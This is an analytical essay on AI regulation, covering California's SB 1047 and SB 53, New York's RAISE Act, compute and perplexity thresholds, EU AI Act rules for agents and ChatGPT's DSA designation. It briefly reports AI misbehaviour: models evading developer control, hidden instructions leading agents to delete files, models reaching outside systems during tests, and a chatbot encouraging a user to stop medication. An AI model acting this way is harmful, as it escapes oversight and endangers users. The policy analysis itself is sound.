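Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it would also have covered modified versions of those models if another company had spent at least $10 million on them. Developers would have had to test their models before release and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), be able to switch off any model they directly controlled. The Hill reported that the bill also sought to make developers liable for severe harm.

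Wiener defended the cost figures by saying they would exempt most startups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). They would also have weakened the bill over time, because as computing got cheaper, 10^26 operations would eventually have cost less than $100 million. The bill would then have stopped covering models of that size, even though they were no safer.

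In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) criticised the category on two grounds. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

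The first complaint is sound, because a model trained only on genetic sequences, with far fewer than 10^26 operations, might help somebody design a pathogen. The second is weaker because it applies a test for one kind of risk to another. Asking about critical decisions and sensitive data makes sense for software that ranks job applicants, but Wiener's bill was about catastrophes. He told KQED that the question was whether large models would make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon. Somebody planning such an attack doesn't need to deploy AI in a high-risk setting, because they can type questions into an ordinary general-purpose chatbot. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the veto that if developers build unsafe systems, the state has no way to enforce limits on what users then do with them. That is too strong for employers and banks, which regulators can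 find and fine, but it seems right for a person who already intends to commit a serious crime.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. Fortune (2024) reported that he asked researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed the bill, to propose new safeguards. It also reported that he wanted a future bill to focus on AI in high-risk environments.

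### What replaced it

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, regulates "frontier models", defined as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must have been trained on broad data, produce general output and be adaptable to many distinct tasks. The definition no longer includes a dollar threshold for training costs, and it does not depend on where the model is used.

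SB 53 does even less to address Newsom's point about small, specialised models. It does not cover a biology model that can only work with genetic sequences, whatever its size, because such a model is not a foundation model. The legislature conceded part of his point by finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law.

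The obligations on developers changed most. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Before it releases a new model, it must publish a short report with the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or silence employees who report dangers.

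Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, what they do about the results, how they use outside assessors and how they protect their models' parameters from theft. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which a law about products on the market would not cover.

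SB 53 specifies the risks as well as the models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
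- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The list of harms excludes information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere. It also excludes biased hiring, however many people it affects. The compute threshold determines which companies have duties, and the list of harms determines what the largest of them must study. This division addresses Newsom's complaint about basic functions better than the definition does. A frontier model that only summarises emails is still covered, but its developer must produce a report and some risk assessments rather than meet a special standard for summarising emails.

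SB 53's rules on incidents are weak. The theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only once it results in death or injury. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and others, who compared SB 53 with the EU AI Act and found that SB 53 has no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to count.

According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators also responded to opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raising the revenue threshold before the bill reached the governor. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models. Newsom accepted the category he had criticised once it came with much lighter duties, which suggests that the bill's opponents had objected more to the duties than to the threshold.

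Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53, including the same $500 million revenue threshold. The act is stricter than SB 53 about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

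### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Legislators count training operations because they expect models trained with more of them to be more capable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why compute appealed to them: the chips are scarce, officials can track them, and the amount of training roughly predicts what a model can do. A developer can also estimate the compute in advance from the planned number of parameters and the amount of training text, as in the EU example. It therefore knows its duties before it has built anything dangerous, whereas capability can only be tested later.

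The threshold also exempts small firms. SB 53's sponsor argued, in a statement reproduced in a California Legislature analysis, that the bill applies only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The model in the running example is far below the threshold, so neither its developer nor any of the developer's four customers has any obligations under SB 53.

People disagree about which models exceed the threshold. Brookings wrote that no current model met it and that it was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. That is hard to reconcile with the sponsor's description of companies already spending such sums, or with Schwab and colleagues' use of the same threshold to separate countries with frontier developers from those without. A company can easily check its own models against the threshold, but this is much harder for anyone else because developers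 rarely publish how much compute they use.

The more serious problem is that developers need less training compute each year to reach the same capability, which the research group Epoch AI attributes to better software. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two thirds a year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two, so a company could then build the same model and have no duties under SB 53. A developer that stays at the frontier will probably use the saved compute to train a stronger model and remain covered. The law would not cover the companies behind that developer, which can be just as dangerous to the public.

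Training has also changed. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a shift from scaling up pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, to reinforcement learning, which produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the acceleration roughly coincided with this shift.

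SB 53 counts the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a company can't avoid the threshold by moving computation into a later stage. But it does not count computation used when the model answers. Reasoning models such as o1-mini, which beat larger models at mathematics, do better partly because they work through a problem at length before replying. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ a good deal in ability, depending on how long users let them work on a problem.

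California's threshold can also miss models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, uses it to generate 10 trillion tokens of worked answers, and trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them. The second training run takes 6 × (20 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about an eightieth of the threshold, although the small model may have gained many of the large one's capabilities. SB 53 counts changes to "a preceding foundation model", and a new model trained on another model's answers does not obviously fit those words. If the same company makes both models, the large one already makes it a frontier developer, but the report it must publish on release covers only the large model. A different company that collected the answers through an ordinary subscription and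 trained the small model would have no obligations under SB 53.

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek used distillation to train several small models on examples written by its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion parameters beat o1-mini on most of the mathematics and science tests that DeepSeek reported. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. That is better than having no rule on distillation, but it still would not have covered DeepSeek's cheaper experiments.

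The threshold is still a reasonable way to choose which companies must write reports, because including one too many does little harm, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that a model below it is safe.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a threshold based on a company's annual spending on AI. It would still apply when a large company distils a big model into a small one, because coverage wouldn't depend on the size of the company's latest model. It would also cover a research programme in which unreleased models do much of the work.

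SB 53 partly regulates companies themselves, through its revenue tier, its rules on internal use and its protections for employees. But the law covers a company only if it has trained or started to train a frontier model, and the company's revenue then determines which obligations apply. Revenue is an odd measure of danger, because a startup could raise $5 billion, spend it all on training, sell nothing, and be exempt from the requirements for a safety framework and risk assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover that startup in full.

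Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would also need a definition of a general-purpose or frontier model, because they want to leave narrow systems out. A maker of driverless cars, for example, may spend $1 billion a year on AI research without ever building a general-purpose model, so the law would have to say which spending counts. A spending test would also miss a small team that downloads a capable open model and removes its safeguards. Entity-based regulation seems better than a compute threshold for watching the handful of leading developers, but no better for everyone else.

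### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 the leading developers began to discuss measuring models more directly. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies use a measure called perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

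Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and a good model gives a high probability to the one that actually comes next. Suppose the correct tokens at three successive points get probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.11 and 1.61, which average 0.80. This average is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and lower is better. Perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, which means that the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

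overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the log-perplexity OpenAI measured for its models on its own internal source code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Small differences matter here because they come from predicting every token in a large body of code, and the last fractions of error are the hardest to remove. Understanding what a difficult program does helps in guessing its next line.

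Pretraining loss fixes the worst fault of a compute threshold because it falls when a developer finds a better way to pretrain a model, even if the compute stays the same. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A count of operations would not have shown how much of this decline came from better methods.

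But the figure describes the model before reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this objection first in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, when he replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. His examples, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates, compare loss with Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a worse score (137 against 149). A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

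Kaplan also thinks the number is easy to manipulate. A company could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones, such as a different way of dividing text into tokens, might be hard to tell from honest engineering.

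His third objection is that a limit on improving pretraining, though meant to make AI safer, would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents.

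In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He looked at reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download and found that, at a fixed perplexity, their capability rose 52 per cent as fast as that of the best open models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If closed models behave the same way, which he doubts anyone can assume, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because the limit would give companies more reason to improve reinforcement learning.

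Larsen and colleagues support a limit anyway, as one part of a larger set of rules. They think slowing some progress is better than slowing none. Each company now measures loss on its own code, but they think an outside body could easily fix this by building a shared dataset. They worry more about methods that companies would discover during a pause and not use. If someone stole those methods, or if the limit were lifted, capability could jump.

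| What changes | Training compute, as SB 53 counts it | Perplexity | Tests of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining methods | Missed | Counted | Counted |
| More reinforcement learning | Adds to the total, whatever it achieves | Missed | Counted |
| More thinking time per answer | Missed | Missed | Counted if testers allow the time |
| Training on a larger model's answers | The larger model's compute is probably missed | Counted in part | Counted |
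| When the developer knows the figure | Before training | After pretraining, with a forecast before | After training |

Kaplan would track loss alongside the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. The last three measures are closer to what people fear than compute or perplexity, but they are harder to write into a statute because the tests keep changing and Anthropic uses its own index. SB 53 avoids this difficulty by letting each large developer define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so two companies can find the same ability in their models and draw different conclusions. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's Department of Technology is to advise legislators on redefining the law's scope from 2027. The department could recommend keeping 10^26 operations as the trigger for basic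 reports and using a common capability test for the heavier duties, though someone would first have to build a test that developers could not choose for themselves.

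## AI agents under EU rules that do not name them

Training compute and perplexity describe a model, but not what happens when a company connects it to an email account. The EU AI Act does not define "agent", put agents in a separate class, or impose duties specific to them. Its rules still apply to agents, but lawyers disagree about how well they fit.

### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A chatbot returns text to the user. An agent usually runs the same kind of model in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a calendar search and an email program. It writes a short instruction, known as a tool call, that names one tool and fills in the details. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses the next step. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, point out that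 the choice of step is probabilistic while the execution mostly follows fixed rules. The same request may therefore lead to different actions on different days, and the software will carry out whichever action the model chooses.

Article 3(1) of the Act lists "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as the outputs of an AI system and does not mention actions. Hacker and Holweg consider this harmless, because the words "such as" make the list a set of examples and every action starts as something the model wrote. They are probably right about the definition, but the Act's duties are harder to apply. Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare the system's accuracy, which makes sense for a credit scorer that the provider can check against repaid loans. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency,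 fairness and local priorities. That task has no agreed correct answers, so an accuracy figure would mean little, though the same would be true of a simple scoring tool that made the same decision.

A provider has to assess an AI system's intended purpose before selling it, which is hard when the system is an agent that plans its own intermediate steps. In its employment examples, the European Commission exempts software that schedules interviews from the high-risk rules, because scheduling does not help to select anyone. Suppose a manager tells an agent to book interviews for a vacancy with forty applicants, but the calendar has only three free slots. To finish the job, the agent has to pick three people. Selecting applicants is a high-risk use, even though the provider sold the agent as a scheduler and the manager asked only for scheduling.

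Human oversight is harder when an agent acts on outside systems. Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor a high-risk system and intervene. A chatbot's reply usually has no effect until somebody reads it, so the reader can decide not to act on it. The agent in the example could send thirty-seven rejections before anyone looked at the first. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that when an action is irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable, reviewing it afterwards is not enough, and the agent should ask for confirmation first. They would pause only the steps that depend on the one awaiting approval, so that the agent can continue its other work.

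They also argue that a written instruction is not a safeguard. A model told not to delete files may delete them anyway, especially if an attacker has hidden other instructions in a document it reads. The vendor should therefore withhold the tool for deleting files. Similarly, an agent that summarises email needs permission to read messages, but not to send or delete them.

Responsibility for an agent is often split among the firm that trained the model, the firm that added tools and instructions and sells the agent, and the firm that uses it. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the model's developer cannot foresee risks that arise only with particular tools in a particular workplace, while the other two firms know much less about the model. National authorities generally enforce the rules for systems, and the Commission's AI Office enforces those for models, so one failure may concern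 two regulators.

An agent can also change while in use. If its memory records that a manager usually passes over applicants with career gaps, it may start ranking them lower. The Act allows for systems that adapt, but if a change affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it, it can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace, which would effectively keep such agents off the market even though the Act does not mention them.

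### The Commission's position and its critics

The European Commission's help-site entry *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions cover them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has an interface, so the rules for both models and systems apply. The Commission singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require developers to build in safeguards. It adds that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive in whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. But the Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

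Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave a similar answer on 16 April 2026. She said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, together with the transparency rules for generative AI (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). This offers limited reassurance, because hardly any duties depend on being a general-purpose *system*. Hacker and Holweg call the difference between these and other AI systems largely theoretical. An agent without a high-risk purpose has few duties beyond respecting the bans and the transparency rules.

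The three academic analyses accept the Commission's starting point. They treat agents as AI systems, apply the rules for models separately to the model inside each agent, and expect the heavy duties to depend on how the agent is used. Nannini and colleagues sort common agents into nine groups, including recruitment, coding, finance and personal assistance. Most are built as a language model that calls tools, but an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties under the Act.

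The analyses differ on when a general agent becomes high-risk. In April 2026, Hacker and Holweg argued that a general purpose is never enough to make a system high-risk. They reasoned that Article 25(1)(c), the rule for companies that repurpose a general system for a high-risk use, would be pointless if every general system were already high-risk. A month later, the Commission's draft guidelines took the opposite approach, treating a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity". Hacker and Holweg's argument does not refute the Commission's approach, because Article 25(1)(c) would still apply to customers who ignore a provider's exclusion.

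Hacker and Holweg also disagree with Nannini and colleagues about whom an agent must tell that it is AI. Suppose an agent fails to book a table through a restaurant's website and emails the restaurant instead. Hacker and Holweg think the email needs no disclosure, because Article 50(1) covers only direct interaction and the restaurant's staff only read the agent's output. Nannini and colleagues would extend transparency to everyone whose rights or interests the agent affects, including people who receive its emails. The Commission's final guidelines of July 2026 list agents among the systems covered by Article 50(1) but require the interaction to be direct, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains. That supports Hacker and Holweg's view for a single message, but if the restaurant replies and the agent answers, the exchange is hard to call indirect.

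They disagree most about reform. Hacker and Holweg see no major urgency, though they want specific amendments, such as minimum intervals at which people must review what a high-risk agent has done. Nannini and colleagues think the Act already addresses the risks in principle and focus on how to comply, starting with an inventory of everything the agent can do and everyone it can affect. Gardhouse and colleagues, the most critical, argue that the Act was written for systems with clear limits, stable risks and clearly separated human roles, and that regulators need to change course soon.

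### A manager asks for a shortlist

The office assistant from the earlier example becomes an agent if its vendor lets it search a mailbox, book meetings and send email. Suppose an employer buys it for general office work, and a manager later tells it to choose the best five of forty job applicants, invite them to interviews and reject the rest.

Choosing five applicants is a high-risk use under Annex III, even though the manager may check the list. In its May 2026 draft, the European Commission states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change what the system is for. By contrast, human involvement can take a tool outside New York City's hiring law.

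The vendor could not avoid the high-risk class by splitting the work among several agents either. The Commission's examples exempt tools that file CVs, schedule interviews or acknowledge applications, so a vendor might build a separate agent for each step and describe only the ranking agent as high-risk. Under the draft, the Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

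Whether the vendor or the employer has the duties depends mainly on whether the vendor excluded hiring as a use in all its materials. If it did, the employer may become the provider. Otherwise, the vendor is the provider under the draft and the employer is only a deployer.

| Firm | Main duties under the Act | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | August 2025; August 2027 for older models |
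| Vendor, in every case | Ensure that people who deal with the assistant directly know it is AI; mark generated content | August 2026; December 2026 for marking by older systems |
| Vendor that did not exclude hiring | All the duties of a high-risk provider | December 2027 |
| Employer, if that vendor is the provider | Competent human oversight, monitoring, informing applicants | December 2027 |
| Employer, if the vendor excluded hiring | Probably the duties of a high-risk provider as well as a deployer | December 2027 |

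The last row includes "probably" because it is unclear whether one instruction changes a system's purpose. Article 25(1)(c) refers to modifying the "intended purpose", which depends on the provider's documents and advertising. A manager who types a single request has written none of these, so the employer could argue that this was misuse rather than a new purpose. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) takes the stricter view that using a general tool for a high-risk purpose can be enough. It also lists the clearer case of an organisation creating an agent to sift CVs. If the manager saves the instruction and the assistant repeats it for every vacancy, the misuse argument is much weaker because the employer has given the software a lasting new purpose.

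The Digital Omnibus amended Article 25(2) to help firms that become providers of software they did not build. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the original provider must now supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But it does not have to do any of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one. So the vendor can probably use one such statement to keep its assistant out of the high-risk class and to avoid having to help the employer.

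The employer cannot demand the same cooperation from the model's developer. Hacker and Holweg report that negotiators removed model providers from this duty, and they want it extended to those providers. They consider it almost impossible for the employer to meet requirements such as the one on training data without the developer's help. The employer is unlikely to find the information it needs in public sources. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Nannini and colleagues cite, covers 30 agent products and reports that fewer than 20 per cent of developers disclose formal safety policies and fewer than 10 per cent report outside safety evaluations.

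The result is harsh but makes some sense. An employer that cannot document the assistant can have a person choose the five applicants and use the software only for the bookings, or it can buy a product sold for recruitment, whose vendor has to do the paperwork. The rule works badly mainly for employers that don't know about it, and managers who use an office assistant are unlikely to know about Article 25.

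Until the high-risk duties start, the applicants have to rely on discrimination law and on EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

### Ways of sorting agents

Annex III puts an assistant that shortlists job applicants in the same class whether it suggests five names or sends the rejections itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four-part profile would separate these cases. If the vendor lets the assistant send email, its efficacy rises while its generality stays the same. But an agent that books travel might have the same profile as one that rejects applicants, so a law based on the profile alone would not reflect why hiring needs special rules.

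Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), sort agents by the role left to the user. They treat autonomy as something a developer chooses, separately from how capable the agent is. Their five levels would look roughly like this in the example:

| User's role | How the shortlisting would work |
|---|---|
| Operator | The manager makes each decision and asks for help with single applications |
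| Collaborator | The manager and the assistant divide the applications and can take over each other's work |
| Consultant | The assistant runs the process and asks the manager what matters for the job |
| Approver | The assistant does everything but asks before it sends rejections |
| Observer | The assistant finishes alone, and the manager can only watch or switch it off |

These levels would be useful for deciding how much oversight a high-risk agent needs, which Article 14 already ties to its autonomy. They would be a poor test of whether the Act applies, because a vendor could avoid the Act by adding an approval button and calling the manager an approver, even if the manager approved every list within two seconds. Nannini and colleagues cite a related warning from the legal scholar Melanie Fink that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures that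 nobody in that position could realistically have prevented.

For contracts, Hacker and Holweg would grade agents by their legal authority, with the grade shown to people as a "traffic light" and to other software as a machine-readable certificate. They also want a list of transactions that no agent may conclude or that need extra safeguards, such as selling a company's core assets. Their example is Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Under their scheme, the airline could have marked the chatbot as authorised to sell ordinary tickets but not to grant discounts, and any discount it promised would have been void. That would make commerce between agents more predictable, but here it would have shifted the loss from the airline to the customer.

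### What governments have adopted

No government seems to have created a separate legal category for AI agents with its own duties. Singapore has come closest. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to set checkpoints where a person must approve an action. Because the framework is voluntary, a company's legal duties don't depend on whether it calls its product an agent, so a loose definition does little harm.

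Other bodies are at an earlier stage. Nannini and colleagues report that the US standards agency NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, covering issues such as hidden instructions in documents and how agents identify themselves to other systems. The OECD published a typology the same month that distinguishes agents by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact. The international standard on AI terminology is under revision and may gain a definition of agents. European standard-setters have already excluded browsers with built-in AI agents from a draft cybersecurity standard for browsers.

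### Whether agents need a class of their own

Hacker and Holweg set out the case for a new class, although they do not yet support one. They imagine a "base agent" that many companies build into their own products, as they now do with general-purpose models. Examining the agent's tools, memory and limits once would be cheaper than having every customer do so. Such an agent might also be dangerous because of what its builder connected to it, even if it runs on a small model below the Act's compute thresholds.

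Their best example is a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world. A mistake could disable many computers, but installing updates on personal laptops is not a listed high-risk use. A builder that did not train the agent's model also has no duties under the chapter on models. This gap arises because neither purpose nor training compute measures the agent's power to act.

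Hacker and Holweg oppose a new class, arguing that most of the risk originates in the model, whose developer may already have to assess it. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most capable models should test them with tools and over sequences of actions, not just with single questions. Further duties would burden small firms that assemble agents from other companies' models. Other laws also cover part of the gap. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices, and could cover the coding agent. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027.

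A legal class of agents would also need a boundary, and the Commission describes the line between agents and other AI as "blurry". If one tool call made a system an agent, the class would include a chatbot that looks up the weather. Vendors could avoid a test based on long independent operation by inserting pauses. A category limited to software that can change other people's systems without confirmation for each change would be easier to defend, and it would cover the coding agent but not the weather chatbot. No new category is needed for the shortlisting assistant, because hiring is already a listed use. But nobody has to give the employer the information it needs to meet its duties, which lawmakers could fix by amending Article 25(2).

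Hacker and Holweg wrote in April 2026 that base agents were still more theoretical than real. Soares reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each since disclosed that models reached real outside systems during tests. Euronews reports in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic concern such cases. These incidents weaken the case for delaying reform. But a class of agents defined like the AI Act's other systems would not have covered them, because duties for systems generally begin when a company sells a product or puts it into service, and these models were still in testing.

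The rules for models may reach further. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office can use its powers against an unreleased model, because the Act focuses on placing products on the market.

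## ChatGPT and Grok under laws written for search engines and social media

The EU AI Act requires little of an ordinary chatbot beyond making clear to people that it is AI. In 2026, two regulators tried instead to deal with chatbots under laws written mainly for search engines and social media, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 and the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023. Neither law has a category for chatbots. The European Commission decided that ChatGPT was a search engine. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, concluded that it could investigate the social network X over sexual images made with Grok, but could not investigate xAI over illegal images made in Grok's own app.

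### ChatGPT as a search engine

The DSA regulates intermediary services, which carry, store or help people find material that mostly comes from others. Its strictest duties apply to "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the definition of an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries "to perform searches of, in principle, all websites", or all websites in one language. The queries can be on any subject, and the service can return results "in any format" that contains information related to the request.

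On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a class that had contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) compares this with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing, and notes that the Commission publishes the companies' own figures without endorsing how they counted. OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, and the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) takes this to mean it must do so by January 2027.

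The Commission's brief public explanation is that ChatGPT responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. In February, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (Stieffatre, 2026) had quoted a Commission source who revealed more of the reasoning. The source said that ChatGPT was like a search engine because it could send people to websites, and that "the conclusion would have been different" if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

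### The search function or the whole chatbot

The Commission's list names "ChatGPT" rather than "ChatGPT search". But the 159.1 million users who triggered the designation are users of the search function, averaged over the six months to March 2026, as Hajdari reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The figure therefore excludes people who used ChatGPT only to chat.

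Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They still expect the duties to apply to the search function, and they leave open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, also leaves this open in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*. The designation names the whole service but is based on its search function, and nobody outside the Commission yet knows how far the duties extend to conversations in which ChatGPT does not search.

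Earlier designations suggest that the Commission can designate a whole product because of one part of it. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, it designated Snapchat for its social networking, not its messaging. It designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because Channels, the app's public broadcasting feature, had 51.7 million users. But private messages and public channels are fairly easy to tell apart, whereas ChatGPT's search and chat functions share one text box, and the software usually determines automatically whether to run a search.

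On a narrow reading of the designation, OpenAI has to assess the risks of only those ChatGPT replies that use web search. If somebody talks to ChatGPT about their depression for two hours and it looks up a local helpline once, OpenAI has to assess the helpline reply but can ignore all the replies that came from what the model learned in training. This matters because some of the worst reported harms come from long conversations. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation of a man whom ChatGPT encouraged to stop taking his medication, use more ketamine and cut himself off from reality, and nothing in its account of the case depends on a web search.

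Article 34(1) of the DSA may support a wider reading. It requires OpenAI to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system. A practical argument for the wider reading is that the same model writes both search and chat replies, so OpenAI can hardly assess how the model summarises search results without assessing how it writes in general. That assessment would cover tendencies such as flattering users or inventing facts, but perhaps not features that matter only in long conversations, such as the model's memory of earlier ones.

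Lorente and Gardhouse would avoid the problem by counting every ChatGPT user as a search user, partly because people don't control when it searches. They say 46 per cent of prompts use search, but the figure may be unreliable because the Forbes article they cite seems, from its title, to be about company culture. They also argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even without web access, because its parameters hold knowledge from much of the internet and work rather like an index. This goes too far, because the definition requires searches of websites, and a model without web access doesn't search any. If learning from websites were enough, nearly every large language model would be a search engine, including one that a software company uses only to write code.

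### Composing an answer and returning results

The case for the designation is good as long as it concerns replies that use the web. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), published six months before the Commission acted, argued that the Commission should look at what a service does for its users, whatever technology it uses. People type a question into ChatGPT for the same reason they type one into Google, and the software looks through websites for them. The definition also allows results in any format, which includes a paragraph with links. The Commission had already taken what it called a "functional approach" to another DSA term, "provider", when it fined X in December 2025.

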